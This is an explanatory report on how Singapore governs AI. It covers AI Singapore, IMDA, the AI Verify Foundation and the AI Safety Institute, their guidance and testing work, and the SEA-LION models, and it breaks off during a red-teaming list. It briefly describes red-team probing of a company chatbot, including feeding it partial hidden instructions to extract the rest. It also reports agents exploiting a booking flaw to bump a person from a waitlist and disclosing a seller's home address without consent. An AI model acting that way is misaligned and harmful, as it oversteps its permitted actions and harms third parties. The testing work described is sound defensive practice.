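# AI Singapore's role in Singapore's AI governance, alongside IMDA, AI Verify and the AI Safety Institute

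## The bodies involved and who funds them

AI Singapore (AISG) is Singapore's national programme for artificial intelligence, which the government launched in May 2017. It has funded research, trained engineers, run AI projects with companies and built SEA-LION, a family of open language models for Southeast Asian languages. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), rather than AISG, issues most of the official guidance on how organisations should build and use AI. IMDA is the government agency that develops and regulates the information, communications and media sector.

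IMDA works with two bodies that focus on testing. The AI Verify Foundation is a company that IMDA set up in 2023 to develop testing tools with industry. In 2024, IMDA designated the Digital Trust Centre (DTC), a research centre at Nanyang Technological University (NTU), as the Singapore AI Safety Institute (Singapore AISI). The National Research Foundation (NRF), the government's research funder, funds both AISG and the DTC.

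Singapore has no general AI law. When the AI Verify Foundation launched in June 2023, IMDA stated that the country did "not currently intend to implement general AI regulation" (release reproduced in Microsoft's *Singapore launches AI Verify Foundation*). The government softened this position slightly in its May 2026 update of the National AI Strategy, saying it would assess the need for "horizontal" AI legislation, which would apply across all sectors. It added that it had found it useful to test its assumptions first through voluntary frameworks, training and sectoral guidance. Verstappen (2025) calls this a "soft-law approach" in *Singapore's AI Ecosystem*, a study for the Netherlands Enterprise Agency. Most of the guidance discussed in the following sections is therefore voluntary, though companies must still follow data protection law and the rules of their own sector.

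### IMDA, and the difference between rules, advice and operations

IMDA is a statutory board, an agency with its own legal identity under an Act of Parliament. Its parent ministry is the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI). The International Science Council's *Singapore AI* (2026) gives a reasonable first outline of the roles: IMDA drives AI governance and industry adoption, MDDI brings the work into one policy framework, and NRF keeps the funding steady. IMDA also provides funding, sharing the cost of the DTC with NRF.

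"Governance" covers several activities, and much of the confusion about AISG comes from treating them as one. A body sets rules when it decides what others must do or, where compliance is voluntary, what the government officially recommends. It advises when it supplies research, expertise or comment that another body can use or ignore. It has an operational role when it runs programmes, awards grants, or builds or tests systems. One organisation can do all three. IMDA writes the Model AI Governance Framework, a series of voluntary guides, and also built the first version of AI Verify, a framework and software toolkit for checking AI systems against governance principles.

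IMDA shares the rule-setting role with agencies that oversee particular sectors. The Monetary Authority of Singapore, which supervises banks and insurers, consulted on its own guidelines for AI risk in 2025, and the Ministry of Health and the Health Sciences Authority updated their AI guidelines for healthcare in 2026. The government said in its strategy update that it expects this sectoral work to deepen because healthcare, finance, transport and critical infrastructure each need their own expertise.

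AI Singapore (AISG) describes the purpose of its "AI Governance" programme pillar as supporting research that reduces the risks of AI. It defines governance broadly, to include laws, markets, networks and standards, and lists liability and compensation among the research areas. If AISG pays a law professor to study who should bear the loss when an AI system causes harm, its role is operational, as a grant-maker. A ministry may later draw on the professor's findings for advice, but only Parliament or a court can change the law on liability.

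### AI Singapore's origin, money and hosts

In the launch announcement of 3 May 2017, MDDI's *AI.SG* (2017), NRF committed up to S$150 million over five years. Six public bodies formed the partnership behind the programme:

- NRF itself
- the Smart Nation and Digital Government Office (SNDGO), then the government's central office for digital policy
- the Economic Development Board
- IMDA
- SGInnovate, which backs technology start-ups
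- Integrated Health Information Systems, which ran technology for public healthcare

IMDA was thus a partner in AISG from the first day, two years before the first edition of the Model Framework.

The founders set three objectives: to apply AI to large problems in society and industry, to invest in the underlying science, and to spread the use of AI among companies, with a target of 100 projects. None concerned regulation. The closest to a governance aim was that they hoped to develop "explainable" AI systems, whose reasoning people can follow, but the announcement presents this as a scientific goal.

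A management committee was to oversee operations, with members from research institutions, government agencies and industry. Its co-chairs were Tan Kok Yam, a deputy secretary in the Prime Minister's Office, and Ho Teck Hua, deputy president of the National University of Singapore (NUS) and AISG's first executive chairman. The pairing of a civil servant with a senior academic suits AISG, a state programme based in universities.

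AISG's later funding is harder to trace because the published sums cover AI research across the country. In 2021 the government added S$180 million for AI research under its five-year research plan to 2025, according to Smart Nation's *National AI Strategy*. In the 2026 strategy update, it put its commitment to public AI research and talent at more than S$1 billion for 2025 to 2030, with NRF's support. The government did not publish AISG's share alongside either sum. The S$150 million from 2017 is the only one of these figures specific to AISG, but it is a ceiling and does not show what NRF actually spent.

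AISG's hosting arrangement has also changed. Earlier documents name only NUS as host, but the footer of AISG's 2026 website names both NUS and NTU and describes AISG as a national programme supported by NRF (AI Singapore, 2026). The footer gives company registration numbers for the two universities but not for AISG. This suggests that AISG is not a separate legal entity and acts through its hosts, though a website footer is weak evidence of legal status.

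AISG's senior staff include academics from both NTU and NUS. A speaker list for a past event at NTU names Luke Ong, an NTU dean, as AISG's chief scientist; Mohan Kankanhalli, an NUS computer scientist, as deputy executive chairman; and Simon Chesterman, an NUS law professor, as senior director for AI governance. Leslie Teo, the senior director of AI products, is an economist who previously worked at the sovereign wealth fund GIC and the ride-hailing company Grab, according to AI Singapore's *Dr Leslie Teo*.

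### Who oversees AI Singapore now

The change of leadership in the summer of 2026 is the best evidence of who oversees AI Singapore now. Ho stepped down on 30 June after nine years, and MDDI and NRF jointly named Christian Wolfrum as his successor from 1 July (MDDI, *Appointment of New Executive Chairman of AI Singapore*, 2026). Wolfrum is deputy president and provost of NTU and was previously vice president for research at ETH Zurich. The permanent secretaries responsible for digital development and for national research each issued a statement, and the announcement commits Wolfrum to working closely with MDDI and NRF.

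The announcement describes AISG as an initiative "driven by" MDDI, IMDA and NRF, with MDDI replacing SNDGO. The Economic Development Board, SGInnovate, the health technology agency and the 2017 management committee no longer appear, so it is unclear whether the committee still meets. MDDI and NRF seem to be the senior government partners, since they announced the new head, and IMDA seems to be the third.

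On its website, in *Smart Nation and Digital Economy*, NRF explains that "implementing agencies" manage its grant schemes and lists the major schemes "outside NRF". The list pairs AISG with "IMDA/National AI Office", just as it pairs the DTC with IMDA and the national cybersecurity research programme with the Cyber Security Agency. This probably means that IMDA and the National AI Office manage AISG's funding on the government's behalf, while NRF remains a source of the money.

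That reading is probably right, but the evidence for it is limited. The column with the agencies' names has no clear label, and NRF does not say whether managing AISG means approving budgets, checking results or choosing priorities. The list is also undated and still uses the names of offices that the government has since reorganised. Nothing in the list suggests that IMDA picks AISG's research projects.

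The National AI Office dates from the first National AI Strategy, of November 2019. The government created it under SNDGO to set the national AI agenda and bring researchers, companies and agencies together, according to Global Government Forum's *Singapore AI strategy signals launch of dedicated unit* (2019). A second strategy followed in December 2023. According to an MDDI recruitment notice, *DD/SAD/AD/SM (Policy and Strategy), National AI Group*, a National AI Group was responsible for carrying out that strategy by 2026, and its staff also help to obtain and allocate money and manpower for it. The notice places the group within the Smart Nation group that MDDI administers. The duties resemble those of the old office, but the notice does not mention the National AI Office or AISG, so it is unclear whether the group inherited the office's part in AISG's funding. A National AI Council under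 Prime Minister Lawrence Wong has sat above all of these bodies since February 2026.

In its May 2026 strategy update, the government counts AISG among the public research institutes, alongside the science agency A*STAR, and credits it with SEA-LION. The government relies on AISG's engineering teams to train practitioners in building language models. It has also given AISG the job of extending its own library of Southeast Asian language data into Project ATLAS, an international collection for languages that lack good open datasets. The chapter on a trusted environment, which covers governance frameworks, testing and possible legislation, mentions the AI Verify Foundation but not AISG. In that chapter, the government also plans to fund safety and security research, partly through new AI Research Centres of Excellence in public research institutes. AISG could conceivably take part in those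 centres, but the government has not assigned it a role in them.

### The AI Verify Foundation

AI Verify Foundation's *About the Foundation* describes the Foundation as a not-for-profit body and a wholly owned subsidiary of IMDA. Company register data in scam.sg's *AI VERIFY FOUNDATION LTD* show that it is a public company limited by guarantee, registered on 31 May 2023, about a week before the public launch. A company of this type has members instead of shareholders. The members hold the rights that shareholders would hold elsewhere and promise to contribute a sum if the company closes with debts.

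Under the AI Verify Foundation's membership charter, its premier and general members have a contract with the company but none of the rights of a company member under the Companies Act. Seven premier members joined at the launch: IMDA, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Red Hat, Salesforce and Aicadium, an AI company owned by the state investor Temasek. More than 50 general members joined with them, and by May 2026 the Foundation had over 250 corporate members.

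Each premier member appoints one representative to a governing committee, and only those representatives vote, with one vote each. Two-thirds of them make a quorum, a simple majority decides, and the chair breaks ties. IMDA promised in its launch release that the premier members would set the Foundation's strategic directions, but under the charter the committee only offers guidance on strategy and helps set the direction of the product roadmap. Google or IBM can therefore outvote IMDA's representative on the committee if enough other members vote with them, but they cannot take control of the company from IMDA.

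AISG was not one of the seven premier members at the launch, and whether it is a general member is unclear. AI Verify Foundation's *What our general members say* includes statements from A*STAR, the Government Technology Agency and Temasek Polytechnic, so public institutions do join. It has no statement from AISG, though a member could have chosen not to write one. There is no positive evidence that AISG is a member. General membership would not give it a vote on the governing committee.

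### The Digital Trust Centre and the AI Safety Institute

The Digital Trust Centre (DTC) is a national research centre for "trust technologies", such as methods for sharing data without exposing private information and tools for judging whether an AI system is trustworthy. NTU hosts it. IMDA and NRF gave it S$50 million, starting on 1 October 2022. On the centre's *About Us* page, its executive director, Lam Kwok Yan, describes the money as a five-year investment. If that schedule holds, the grant runs out in autumn 2027. Like AISG, but on a narrower subject, the centre runs research grant calls, lends engineers to companies and trains researchers, with a target of 100.

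IMDA designated the existing DTC as Singapore's AI Safety Institute on 22 May 2024, according to a two-line notice from NTU, *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024). The centre kept its host and its earlier work, and Lam heads both the DTC and the institute. The only funding the institute names in its description of itself is the S$50 million grant, which IMDA and NRF had awarded more than a year before the designation. It is not public how much of the grant now pays for AI safety rather than data sharing and the DTC's other subjects.

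The designation also gave the university no power to make policy. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *About Us* describes a partnership in which IMDA is the "overall government agency". IMDA develops baseline policy and represents the institute in dealings with other governments and their safety institutes. The DTC works with IMDA on technical work, including testing AI systems and studying their effects on society. "Singapore AISI" can therefore refer to either IMDA's policy staff or the university's researchers, depending on the context.

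AISG is not part of this arrangement, although it shares a host and two government backers with the DTC. AISG and the safety institute do not report to each other, but they can easily cooperate because NTU's provost now chairs AISG and another senior NTU academic runs the institute.

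## How IMDA, the AI Verify Foundation and the AI Safety Institute write guidance and test AI

Singapore's official advice on responsible AI starts with the Model Framework guides, the first of which appeared in 2019. A company can follow the guides, check its own system with AI Verify or hire an outside firm to test it. The Singapore AISI researches better ways to test AI. AISG has a small part in this work. It does not appear in the credits of the 2020, 2024 and 2026 guides, though it has applied the Model Framework in its own projects.

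### The Model Framework, 2019 to 2026

The Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) released the first edition of the framework at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 23 January 2019. PDPC and IMDA are legally the same body, because the Personal Data Protection Act designates IMDA as the commission. The text grew out of a June 2018 discussion paper, according to PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2019). In *A Proposed Model AI Governance Framework for Public Consultation* (2019), PDPC invited organisations to try the guide and comment by 30 June. The Non-Profit Working Group on AI, a group of data scientists, AI researchers and academics, replied in its *Response to the PDPC's "A Proposed Model AI Governance Framework"* (2019).

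The second edition, PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020), rests on two principles. Decisions made with AI should be explainable, transparent and fair, and AI systems should be "human-centric", with people's well-being and safety as the main concern. PDPC asks organisations to apply these principles in four areas:

- Internal governance: give staff clear roles and training, and set procedures for managing risk.
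- Human involvement: decide how closely a person should oversee decisions, given how severe, likely and reversible the harm from a mistake would be.
- Operations: reduce bias in data and models, and check that a model is robust and its results reproducible.
- Communication: tell users how the organisation uses AI and, where possible, let them give feedback.

PDPC left legal liability out of the guide's scope and suggested that a research centre at Singapore Management University could explore it. PDPC did not refer readers to AISG, although AISG lists liability among its research areas.

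Generative AI brought problems that the 2020 edition did not address, such as false but plausible answers and disputes over copyright. The AI Verify Foundation and IMDA consulted on a new guide in early 2024 and published the final version by June. The AI Verify Foundation's *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* (2024) covers nine subjects: accountability, data, trusted development and deployment, incident reporting, testing and assurance, security, content provenance, safety research, and AI for the public good.

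The 2024 guide addresses governments and model developers as well as companies that use AI. Under the guide, developers, cloud providers and companies that deploy applications should divide responsibility according to how much control each has. Developers should also publish a "food label" for each model, covering its training data, test results, known risks and intended use. For potentially high-risk models, the AI Verify Foundation and IMDA said policymakers could define a risk threshold above which extra oversight would apply.

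The most recent guide deals with AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks over several steps, such as updating a customer database or making a payment. IMDA developed it, and the government launched it at Davos on 22 January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). IMDA revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. In IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the agency asks organisations to do four things:

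- Assess the risks before deployment and limit the tools and data an agent can use.
- Make named people accountable, and require human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions.
- Test agents before deployment, release them gradually and monitor them afterwards.
- Tell users what an agent can do, and train staff who work with one.

IMDA separates an agent's "action-space", which is what its tools and permissions allow, from its autonomy, which is how far it decides its own steps. A company can reduce risk by limiting either. For example, it could let an agent plan freely but only read a database, or let it change records but only by a fixed procedure. IMDA accepts that people cannot continuously oversee every agent at scale, so it suggests monitoring how often staff override an agent. A very low rate may mean that they approve its actions without checking.

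The agentic guide is also voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* points out.

### AI Singapore's place in the guidance

The 2020, 2024 and May 2026 guides each list the organisations and individuals thanked for feedback. AISG is not on any of the lists, although other public research bodies appear. PDPC credited A*STAR in 2020, and the AI Verify Foundation and IMDA credited A*STAR and the DTC in 2024. In 2026, IMDA thanked eight government bodies, including MDDI, the Cyber Security Agency and the Monetary Authority of Singapore.

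The closest link is Simon Chesterman, AISG's senior director for AI governance. The AI Verify Foundation and IMDA thanked him in 2024 as an individual, without an affiliation, so his contribution is not evidence that AISG took part as an organisation. AISG's staff may have given informal advice that the lists don't record.

The Advisory Council on the Ethical Use of AI and Data separately advised PDPC. The council's eleven members were company leaders and advocates for social and consumer interests, according to IMDA's *AI Governance Initiatives* (2020).

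AISG's documented role is as a user of the guidance. PDPC's *Volume 2*, a collection of case studies, has a special section on how AISG applied the Model Framework in 100 Experiments, its programme of AI projects with companies. The partners were IBM, RenalTeam, Sompo and VersaFleet. PDPC kept control of the text of the guidance.

### How AI Verify checks a system

AI Verify gives organisations a way to show that they follow principles like those in the Model Framework. IMDA released it for an international pilot in May 2022 and made it open source in 2023. IMDA's *About artificial intelligence (AI)* gives its 11 principles:

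- transparency
- explainability
- repeatability or reproducibility
- safety
- security
- robustness
- fairness
- data governance
- accountability
- human agency and oversight
- inclusive growth, and societal and environmental well-being

Software cannot measure most of these. Testing a model's output, for example, cannot show whether a company has put someone in charge of the model. AI Verify therefore combines process checks, in which the company works through a checklist and records its practices, with technical tests, in which the software runs the model on data and measures the results.

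The technical tests cover fairness, explainability and robustness, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Where is your organisation on your responsible AI journey* (2024). For the other eight principles, a reader depends mainly on the company's own account of its practices.

The company runs the toolkit on its own systems and gets a report, which it can choose to share. IMDA originally designed the technical tests for models that classify cases or predict numbers from tables and images. It has since extended the testing framework to generative AI, according to IMDA's page *Artificial Intelligence in Singapore*, last updated in May 2025.

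### An example: testing a loan model for fairness

Suppose a bank wants to use a model to approve or refuse loans. It tests the model on the records of 2,000 past borrowers, 1,000 each from group A and group B. The bank knows who repaid, so it can count the model's mistakes. The figures in this example are invented.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers who repaid | 800 | 500 |
| Repaid, but the model would refuse them | 80 (10%) | 100 (20%) |
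| Borrowers who defaulted | 200 | 500 |
| Defaulted, but the model would approve them | 40 (20%) | 20 (4%) |
| Correct decisions overall | 88% | 88% |
| Approvals overall | 76% | 42% |

The model is equally accurate for both groups, but it rejects reliable borrowers in group B twice as often as those in group A. A fairness test that compares error rates shows this gap.

The bank still has to decide what would be fair. It could adjust the model until group B had the same error rates as group A, 10% and 20%. The model would then approve 450 of the 500 people in group B who repaid and 100 of the 500 who defaulted. That is 55% of group B, still well below group A's 76%. Because the groups repaid at different rates, the bank could equalise both error rates and approval rates only with a model that was as likely to approve people who defaulted as people who repaid.

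IMDA says AI Verify "does not set ethical standards", so the bank has to choose a measure itself and defend it. The bank can use the process checks to document how it did so.

IMDA also warns that AI Verify does not guarantee that a system is safe or free from bias. In this example, the records cover only people who received loans, not applicants the bank turned away. Future applicants may also differ from past ones. Because the bank ran the test itself, readers of the report have to trust its choice of data.

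### Outside testers: the pilot, the Sandbox and accreditation

Independent testers can reduce that reliance on the company. In February 2025, the AI Verify Foundation and IMDA launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which brought together specialist testing firms and companies deploying generative AI applications. IMDA's *Singapore announces new AI Safety initiatives at the global AI Action Summit* (2025) lists the pilot's aims: to develop good testing practice, help a market for outside testing grow and provide practical input for governance frameworks. By late May, the organisers had released the pilot's findings, and IMDA was offering a starter kit with voluntary guidelines for testing applications built on large language models.

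The Global AI Assurance Sandbox followed the pilot and continued to pair testers with companies. Lim How Khang, who teaches law and computer science at Singapore Management University, writes in *Assurance as Infrastructure* (2026) that its purpose is to turn one-off tests into shared practices that others can reuse.

One Sandbox test involved the property company City Developments Limited (CDL), whose internal AI system answers staff questions about the business. CDL worried that the system might give employees information they weren't allowed to see. A local consultancy, Knovel Engineering, tested for this with seven user accounts across four areas of data, according to IMDA's agentic guide.

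Knovel's testers logged in with restricted accounts and asked increasingly indirect questions about other parts of the business. For example, a user with access only to property data might ask about a hotel's quarterly revenue. The testers then compared the answers with those given to authorised users. They also gave the system partly correct versions of its hidden instructions to see whether it would fill in the missing parts. The test was designed to assess CDL's application and its access controls, not the underlying language model for other uses.

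The AI Verify Foundation launched its AI Tester Accreditation Programme in October 2026, after the 2024 guide had suggested that Singapore could eventually accredit testers. The first five firms are AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan, according to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026). Each firm goes through technical, operational and financial evaluations, and its accreditation lasts one year. Accreditation helps companies identify competent testers, but it covers specific skills, so an accredited firm is not necessarily qualified to test every type of AI system.

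The programme's independence deserves scrutiny because the same firms have several roles. All of the five except Vulcan commented on IMDA's agentic guide. In 2025, IMDA also listed Resaro as a premier member of the Foundation, which carries a vote on its governing committee. Some overlap is hard to avoid in a small, new market, and there is no evidence that it affected the results. It is unclear whether the committee has any say in which firms the Foundation accredits.

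### What the Singapore AI Safety Institute adds

The Singapore AISI works on the science behind these tests. IMDA's *About Trust Technologies* lists the institute's research areas as testing methods, safe model design, AI-generated content, and governance and policy. The institute has an advisory role in policy, providing "science-based input" to IMDA's governance work.

It also helps test the models themselves. Singapore helped lead the testing work of an international network of AI safety institutes and released a joint testing report with Japan in February 2025. Developers train and test most models mainly in English, so the network tested whether safeguards also work in other languages. Language and technical experts checked models in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu.

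The tests covered five categories of harm: violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property, privacy and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules). IMDA announced the design without giving results for individual languages or categories. Of the ten languages, only Malay is native to Southeast Asia, so the exercise covered little of the region that AISG's SEA-LION models serve. IMDA's separate red-teaming challenge, in which people tried to provoke biased answers, included SEA-LION.

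### From research to a guide for testing agents

Agents need different tests from chatbots because they can cause harm through their actions even when their final answer looks correct. In its agentic guide, IMDA advises organisations to check whether an agent completes its task, follows company policy, uses the right tools with the right permissions and copes with errors. It also advises them to test agents both alone and together, and to repeat the tests because an agent may behave differently on the same task.

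A trial by Google, IMDA, the Cyber Security Agency and the Government Technology Agency, using agents that operate a computer through its screen, showed why testers need to see each step an agent takes. One agent helped people apply for social assistance, and the testers checked whether it left out irrelevant personal details. It included such details in a significant number of cases. The record of its reasoning showed that it sometimes treated the details as relevant or assumed it had to pass on everything it received. The testers could then see which instructions to make more specific.

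In October 2026, IMDA published the Starter Kit for Testing Agentic Systems for Safety and Reliability, the guidelines it had promised when it launched the agentic framework in January. The kit has four steps: identify the risks, design the tests, analyse the results and logs, and keep monitoring and retesting. It draws on work from the Sandbox and the Singapore AISI, and on consultations with more than 20 industry participants, according to AsiaOne. The institute and its Korean counterpart have also jointly tested agents for data leaks, a risk that CDL examined in the Sandbox.

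At the launch, IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, gave examples of agents going wrong. One exploited a flaw in a gym's booking system to remove another person from a waiting list. Another, while handling an online sale, gave the seller's home address to a buyer and arranged a visit without the seller's knowledge.

### The debate over voluntary guidance

The main weakness of this approach is that most testing happens where a company puts AI to use. Lim, who largely supports the approach, argues that this leaves a gap. If a Singapore bank's loan model discriminates, the regulator that already supervises the bank can hold it responsible. But a failure in a widely used underlying model, or an AI-assisted cyberattack from abroad, may involve no Singapore company that a regulator can hold responsible. Lim expects security agencies or future legislation to deal with such risks.

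Testing methods are also limited. In the 2024 guide, the AI Verify Foundation and IMDA acknowledged that the two usual methods, benchmarks (fixed sets of questions) and red teaming, "still fall far short" of a robust assessment of a model's performance and safety. A company could therefore follow the guidance, pass its tests and still deploy a model with a serious undetected flaw.

The government argues that guardrails should leave space for innovation, as MDDI put it when launching the agentic framework. Lim supports this view, arguing that a small country's laws alone cannot change how foreign companies build advanced models, and that voluntary testing lets regulators learn what works before they make anything compulsory. Lim also argues that existing laws cover many harms and that Parliament can act quickly when they do not, as in 2024, when it passed a ban on certain deepfakes in election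 advertising in about five weeks.

Voluntary guidance can also gain force without a new law. Lim points out that government buyers, insurers and large customers may start to require the recommended tests.

Allen, Loo and Luna Campoverde (2025), in *Governing intelligence*, agree that the state's ability to intervene quickly sets Singapore apart, but caution that it is too early to tell whether the strategy works. They also note that Singapore has no product liability laws. People harmed by an AI system can still sue under contract or tort law, or rely on statutes covering the sale of goods and personal data.

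The argument from speed is more convincing for visible harms such as scams and deepfakes than for flaws in underlying models. Parliament can respond quickly only once someone has noticed a problem, and a hidden flaw could spread to many systems before then. The Singapore AISI's tests may help find such flaws earlier, but its role is advisory, and its published remit does not give it the power to make developers fix them.

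IMDA has begun to address part of the gap. In June 2026 it formed an AI safety partnership with Microsoft because, the two argued, AI is moving too fast for any single organisation to manage, according to CNA's *Singapore deepens AI safety push with IMDA-Microsoft partnership* (2026). In October IMDA announced a taskforce to help the telecommunications and media sector defend against AI-enabled cyberattacks. The taskforce expects to publish practical guidelines in the first half of 2027.

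## What AI Singapore does: governance research, expert advice and the SEA-LION models

AI Singapore (AISG) funds research on AI governance, advises other bodies and builds the SEA-LION language models. Of these activities, the work around SEA-LION is the most visible in IMDA's publications. IMDA has used the models in two safety exercises and cited related research on harmful content in Southeast Asian languages.

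### The AI Governance pillar

The AI Governance pillar's mission is to make AI both trustworthy and trusted, so that people benefit from it, according to AI Singapore's *AI Governance Pillar Research Grant Call 2023* (2023). Simon Chesterman, also a vice provost at NUS, still headed the pillar in August 2026, according to his Global Young Scientists Summit (GYSS) speaker profile, *Simon Chesterman*.

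The pillar held its first research symposium in June 2023, during the Asia Tech x Singapore conference. In October it began a series of roundtables for government, industry and academia. Participants in the first discussed how developers and the companies that deploy AI should divide responsibility for a system. The 2024 guide to generative AI addressed the same question a few months later, but there is no evidence that the roundtable influenced it. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Deloitte hosted later meetings in Singapore, and the series also included meetings in Bangkok, Kuala Lumpur, Jakarta, Manila and Vientiane. AISG's website also lists a course on AI ethics and governance.

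Much of this work now appears under the name of the NUS AI Institute, which is at one of AISG's two host universities. The institute's *AI Governance and Policy* lists Chesterman, Hahn Jungpil, Eric Orlowski and Hakim Norhashim as its team, and the institute's *AI Governance Roundtables* credits that team with the whole series since 2023. But summaries on the institute's site name AISG as a convenor of several of these meetings, including the one in Manila in July 2025.

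The most likely explanation is that one small team works under both names. Orlowski, for instance, signed an earlier article as a research fellow at AISG. Publications seem to have shifted towards NUS, but there is no sign of a formal transfer. AISG still lists governance grants and roundtables on its site, and Chesterman keeps his title there.

This overlap makes it easy to mistake a professor's opinion for AISG's. Chesterman and the computer scientist Wendy Hall have called for an international AI agency. Hahn has written that a global pause in AI development deserves serious thought but is structurally unlikely. They published these views under their own names and did not commit AISG to them. The roundtable reports are also weak evidence of AISG's position, because they mainly summarise participants' discussions.

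### How the research grants work

Lead researchers applying to the 2023 call needed a full-time post at a Singapore university or research institution. People from companies and start-ups could join only as collaborators, and the research had to take place in Singapore. The pillar's scientific committee and AISG judged the proposals on scientific quality, novelty, feasibility, the team's record, likely impact and budget, and applicants could not appeal.

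A project with a single lead researcher could receive up to S$300,000 over three years. The limit was S$800,000 for projects with several leads, disciplines or institutions. Both limits included 30% for overheads.

AISG named three focus areas: disinformation, the effects of ChatGPT on education and skills, and fairness in AI testing. On fairness, it asked how researchers should handle differences between a mathematical definition of fairness and what the public considers fair. It also asked how testing tools could account for values that are disputed or change over time. These questions apply directly to AI Verify, which leaves the choice of ethical standard to the company running the test.

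In April 2025 the research and governance pillars launched a call together. AI Singapore's *AI Research-Governance Joint Grant Call 2025* (2025) offered up to S$1.2 million per project, again over three years, and set four themes:

- discrimination in life opportunities
- copyright
- social resilience, including the effects of disinformation and of dependence on AI
- control of agents, including alignment and safety, communication, and evaluation and trust

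"Alignment" here means getting an AI system to act as its designers and users intend. For AI agents, AISG wanted projects to combine technical methods for assessing performance with frameworks that make clear who is responsible.

The 2025 call offered more money but gave most of it to technical work. AI experts could receive up to S$900,000 of each grant, and researchers in the social sciences, humanities and arts up to S$300,000. In 2023, AISG set no such split and particularly sought proposals from fields such as anthropology, law and philosophy.

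AISG expects the research to contribute "eventually" to frameworks and policies, but there is no documented case of IMDA or the AI Verify Foundation adopting a result from one of these grants. This may be partly because the projects are recent. Those from the 2023 call were due to start in January 2024, so the longest would finish around the end of 2026. Those from the joint call were due to start on 1 January 2026, three weeks before the government launched its guide to AI agents, so they came too late to shape its first version but could inform later ones.

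AISG had also run a grant call for governance research in 2021, according to its *AI Governance Research Grant Call Awardees*. It also funds some safety-related engineering outside the governance pillar. Its *S$20M research funding to address challenges* describes two competitions, one on robust AI and one on discovering new materials. An evaluation committee chose five projects from 16 proposals for the first stage of funding. One robust AI project is on "moving target" defence, which keeps changing a system so that attackers cannot rely on a fixed weakness.

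AISG and its scientific committee select the projects that AISG funds, but IMDA has a more direct link to governance research at Singapore Management University, where it and NRF funded a separate programme.

### Standards and advice to public bodies

AISG lists AI standards among its activities for professionals, companies and government. Standards are technical documents that set out agreed ways of doing something, such as testing a product, and customers can require suppliers to follow them. Enterprise Singapore, the national standards body, publishes Singapore's standards. AISG can contribute expertise to them but cannot issue them.

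AISG has also helped the armed forces' AI centre with a governance framework. This is a clearer example of advice than the roundtables, because AISG helped a specific public body with a specific task. The armed forces still decide what rules their staff and systems must follow.

### SEA-LION and the national language model programme

As SEA-LION's developer, AISG decides, among other things, which languages to train it on and which existing model to start from. SEA-LION is part of the S$70 million National Multimodal LLM Programme, in which IMDA is a partner. "Multimodal" models can work with speech or images as well as text. The programme aims to produce models that suit Southeast Asian cultures and can follow users who switch between languages, according to *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026), an international comparison of government policies.

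AISG adapts models that other developers have released. It built earlier versions of SEA-LION on Google's Gemma, and the version it described in September 2026 on NVIDIA's Nemotron 3. In the technical report, *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026), AISG acknowledges NRF's support through a funding initiative for national language models.

To make this version, AISG trained Nemotron further on Southeast Asian languages, translations, reasoning problems and code. It then had the model write answers and used a larger NVIDIA model to correct them piece by piece. The larger of the two SEA-LION models scored 63.4 on AISG's regional test suite, compared with 49.3 for the NVIDIA model it was built on.

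Starting from another company's model saves money but brings limitations. Language models split text into small units called tokens, and AISG kept NVIDIA's method for this. For Khmer, Lao and Tamil, that method produces about five times as many tokens as AISG's earlier one. The model can therefore process less text in these languages at once, and AISG suspects that it also learns less from the training data.

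### Testing safety in Southeast Asian languages

*SEA-HELM* (Susanto, Hulagadri and colleagues, 2025) introduced the regional test suite, which AISG developed with a researcher from Stanford University. The suite covers safety as well as language skills and cultural knowledge. AISG has since added SEA-SafeguardBench, which tests whether a model can recognise harmful requests and responses.

*SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), whose researchers include members of the SEA-LION team, tested existing safeguard models. These are separate from the chatbot and check what a user asks or what the chatbot answers, so that an application can block harmful content. The benchmark contains 13,830 prompts and 7,810 responses, all approved by native speakers. The safeguard models performed consistently worse on Southeast Asian languages and contexts than their strong English results would suggest.

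Translating English safety data into regional languages works poorly, because the translations are often bad and the data leave out sensitive local subjects such as food, traditions and history. *SEA-Guard* (2026) describes safeguard models meant to avoid these problems, trained on culturally specific data in English and seven Southeast Asian languages.

SEA-LION's safety results are uneven. The table gives AISG's scores for the larger model and the NVIDIA model it started from. A score of zero means no better than guessing, and higher is better.

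| Language | NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Super | SEA-LION v4.8, larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Burmese | 0.0 | 10.2 |
| Filipino | 45.2 | 41.9 |
| Indonesian | 55.2 | 49.3 |
| Malay | 21.4 | 34.7 |
| Tamil | 0.0 | 65.6 |
| Thai | 30.4 | 32.3 |
| Vietnamese | 47.4 | 47.5 |

AISG's training greatly improved the model's ability to recognise harmful content in Tamil, but its scores fell in Filipino and Indonesian. AISG included no Filipino text in the first stage of training but gave Indonesian a large share, so a shortage of data cannot fully explain the lower scores. The smaller SEA-LION model still scored zero in Burmese and Tamil.

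These scores measure how well a model can identify harmful content, not how often it produces such content. IMDA used human testers to study what models write.

### The 2024 red-teaming challenge

In November and December 2024, IMDA and Humane Intelligence, a US non-profit that organises public tests of AI, ran an exercise in which more than 350 participants tested SEA-LION, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, Cohere's Aya and Meta's Llama for cultural bias. Experts from nine Asia-Pacific countries met in Singapore, and others took part online. The Singapore AISI's *IMDA's AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025) presents the exercise as support for testing by the international network of safety institutes.

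AISG supplied SEA-LION for the exercise and was the partner institute for Singapore. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), the partner institutes helped identify each country's experts. Singapore's experts worked in English and Malay. SEA-LION was the only one of the four models with official support for Malay, so it was probably among the three they tested.

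The organisers ran the exercise in four stages:

- Experts from each country chose the kinds of bias that concerned them most. Singapore's chose race, religion and socio-economic status.
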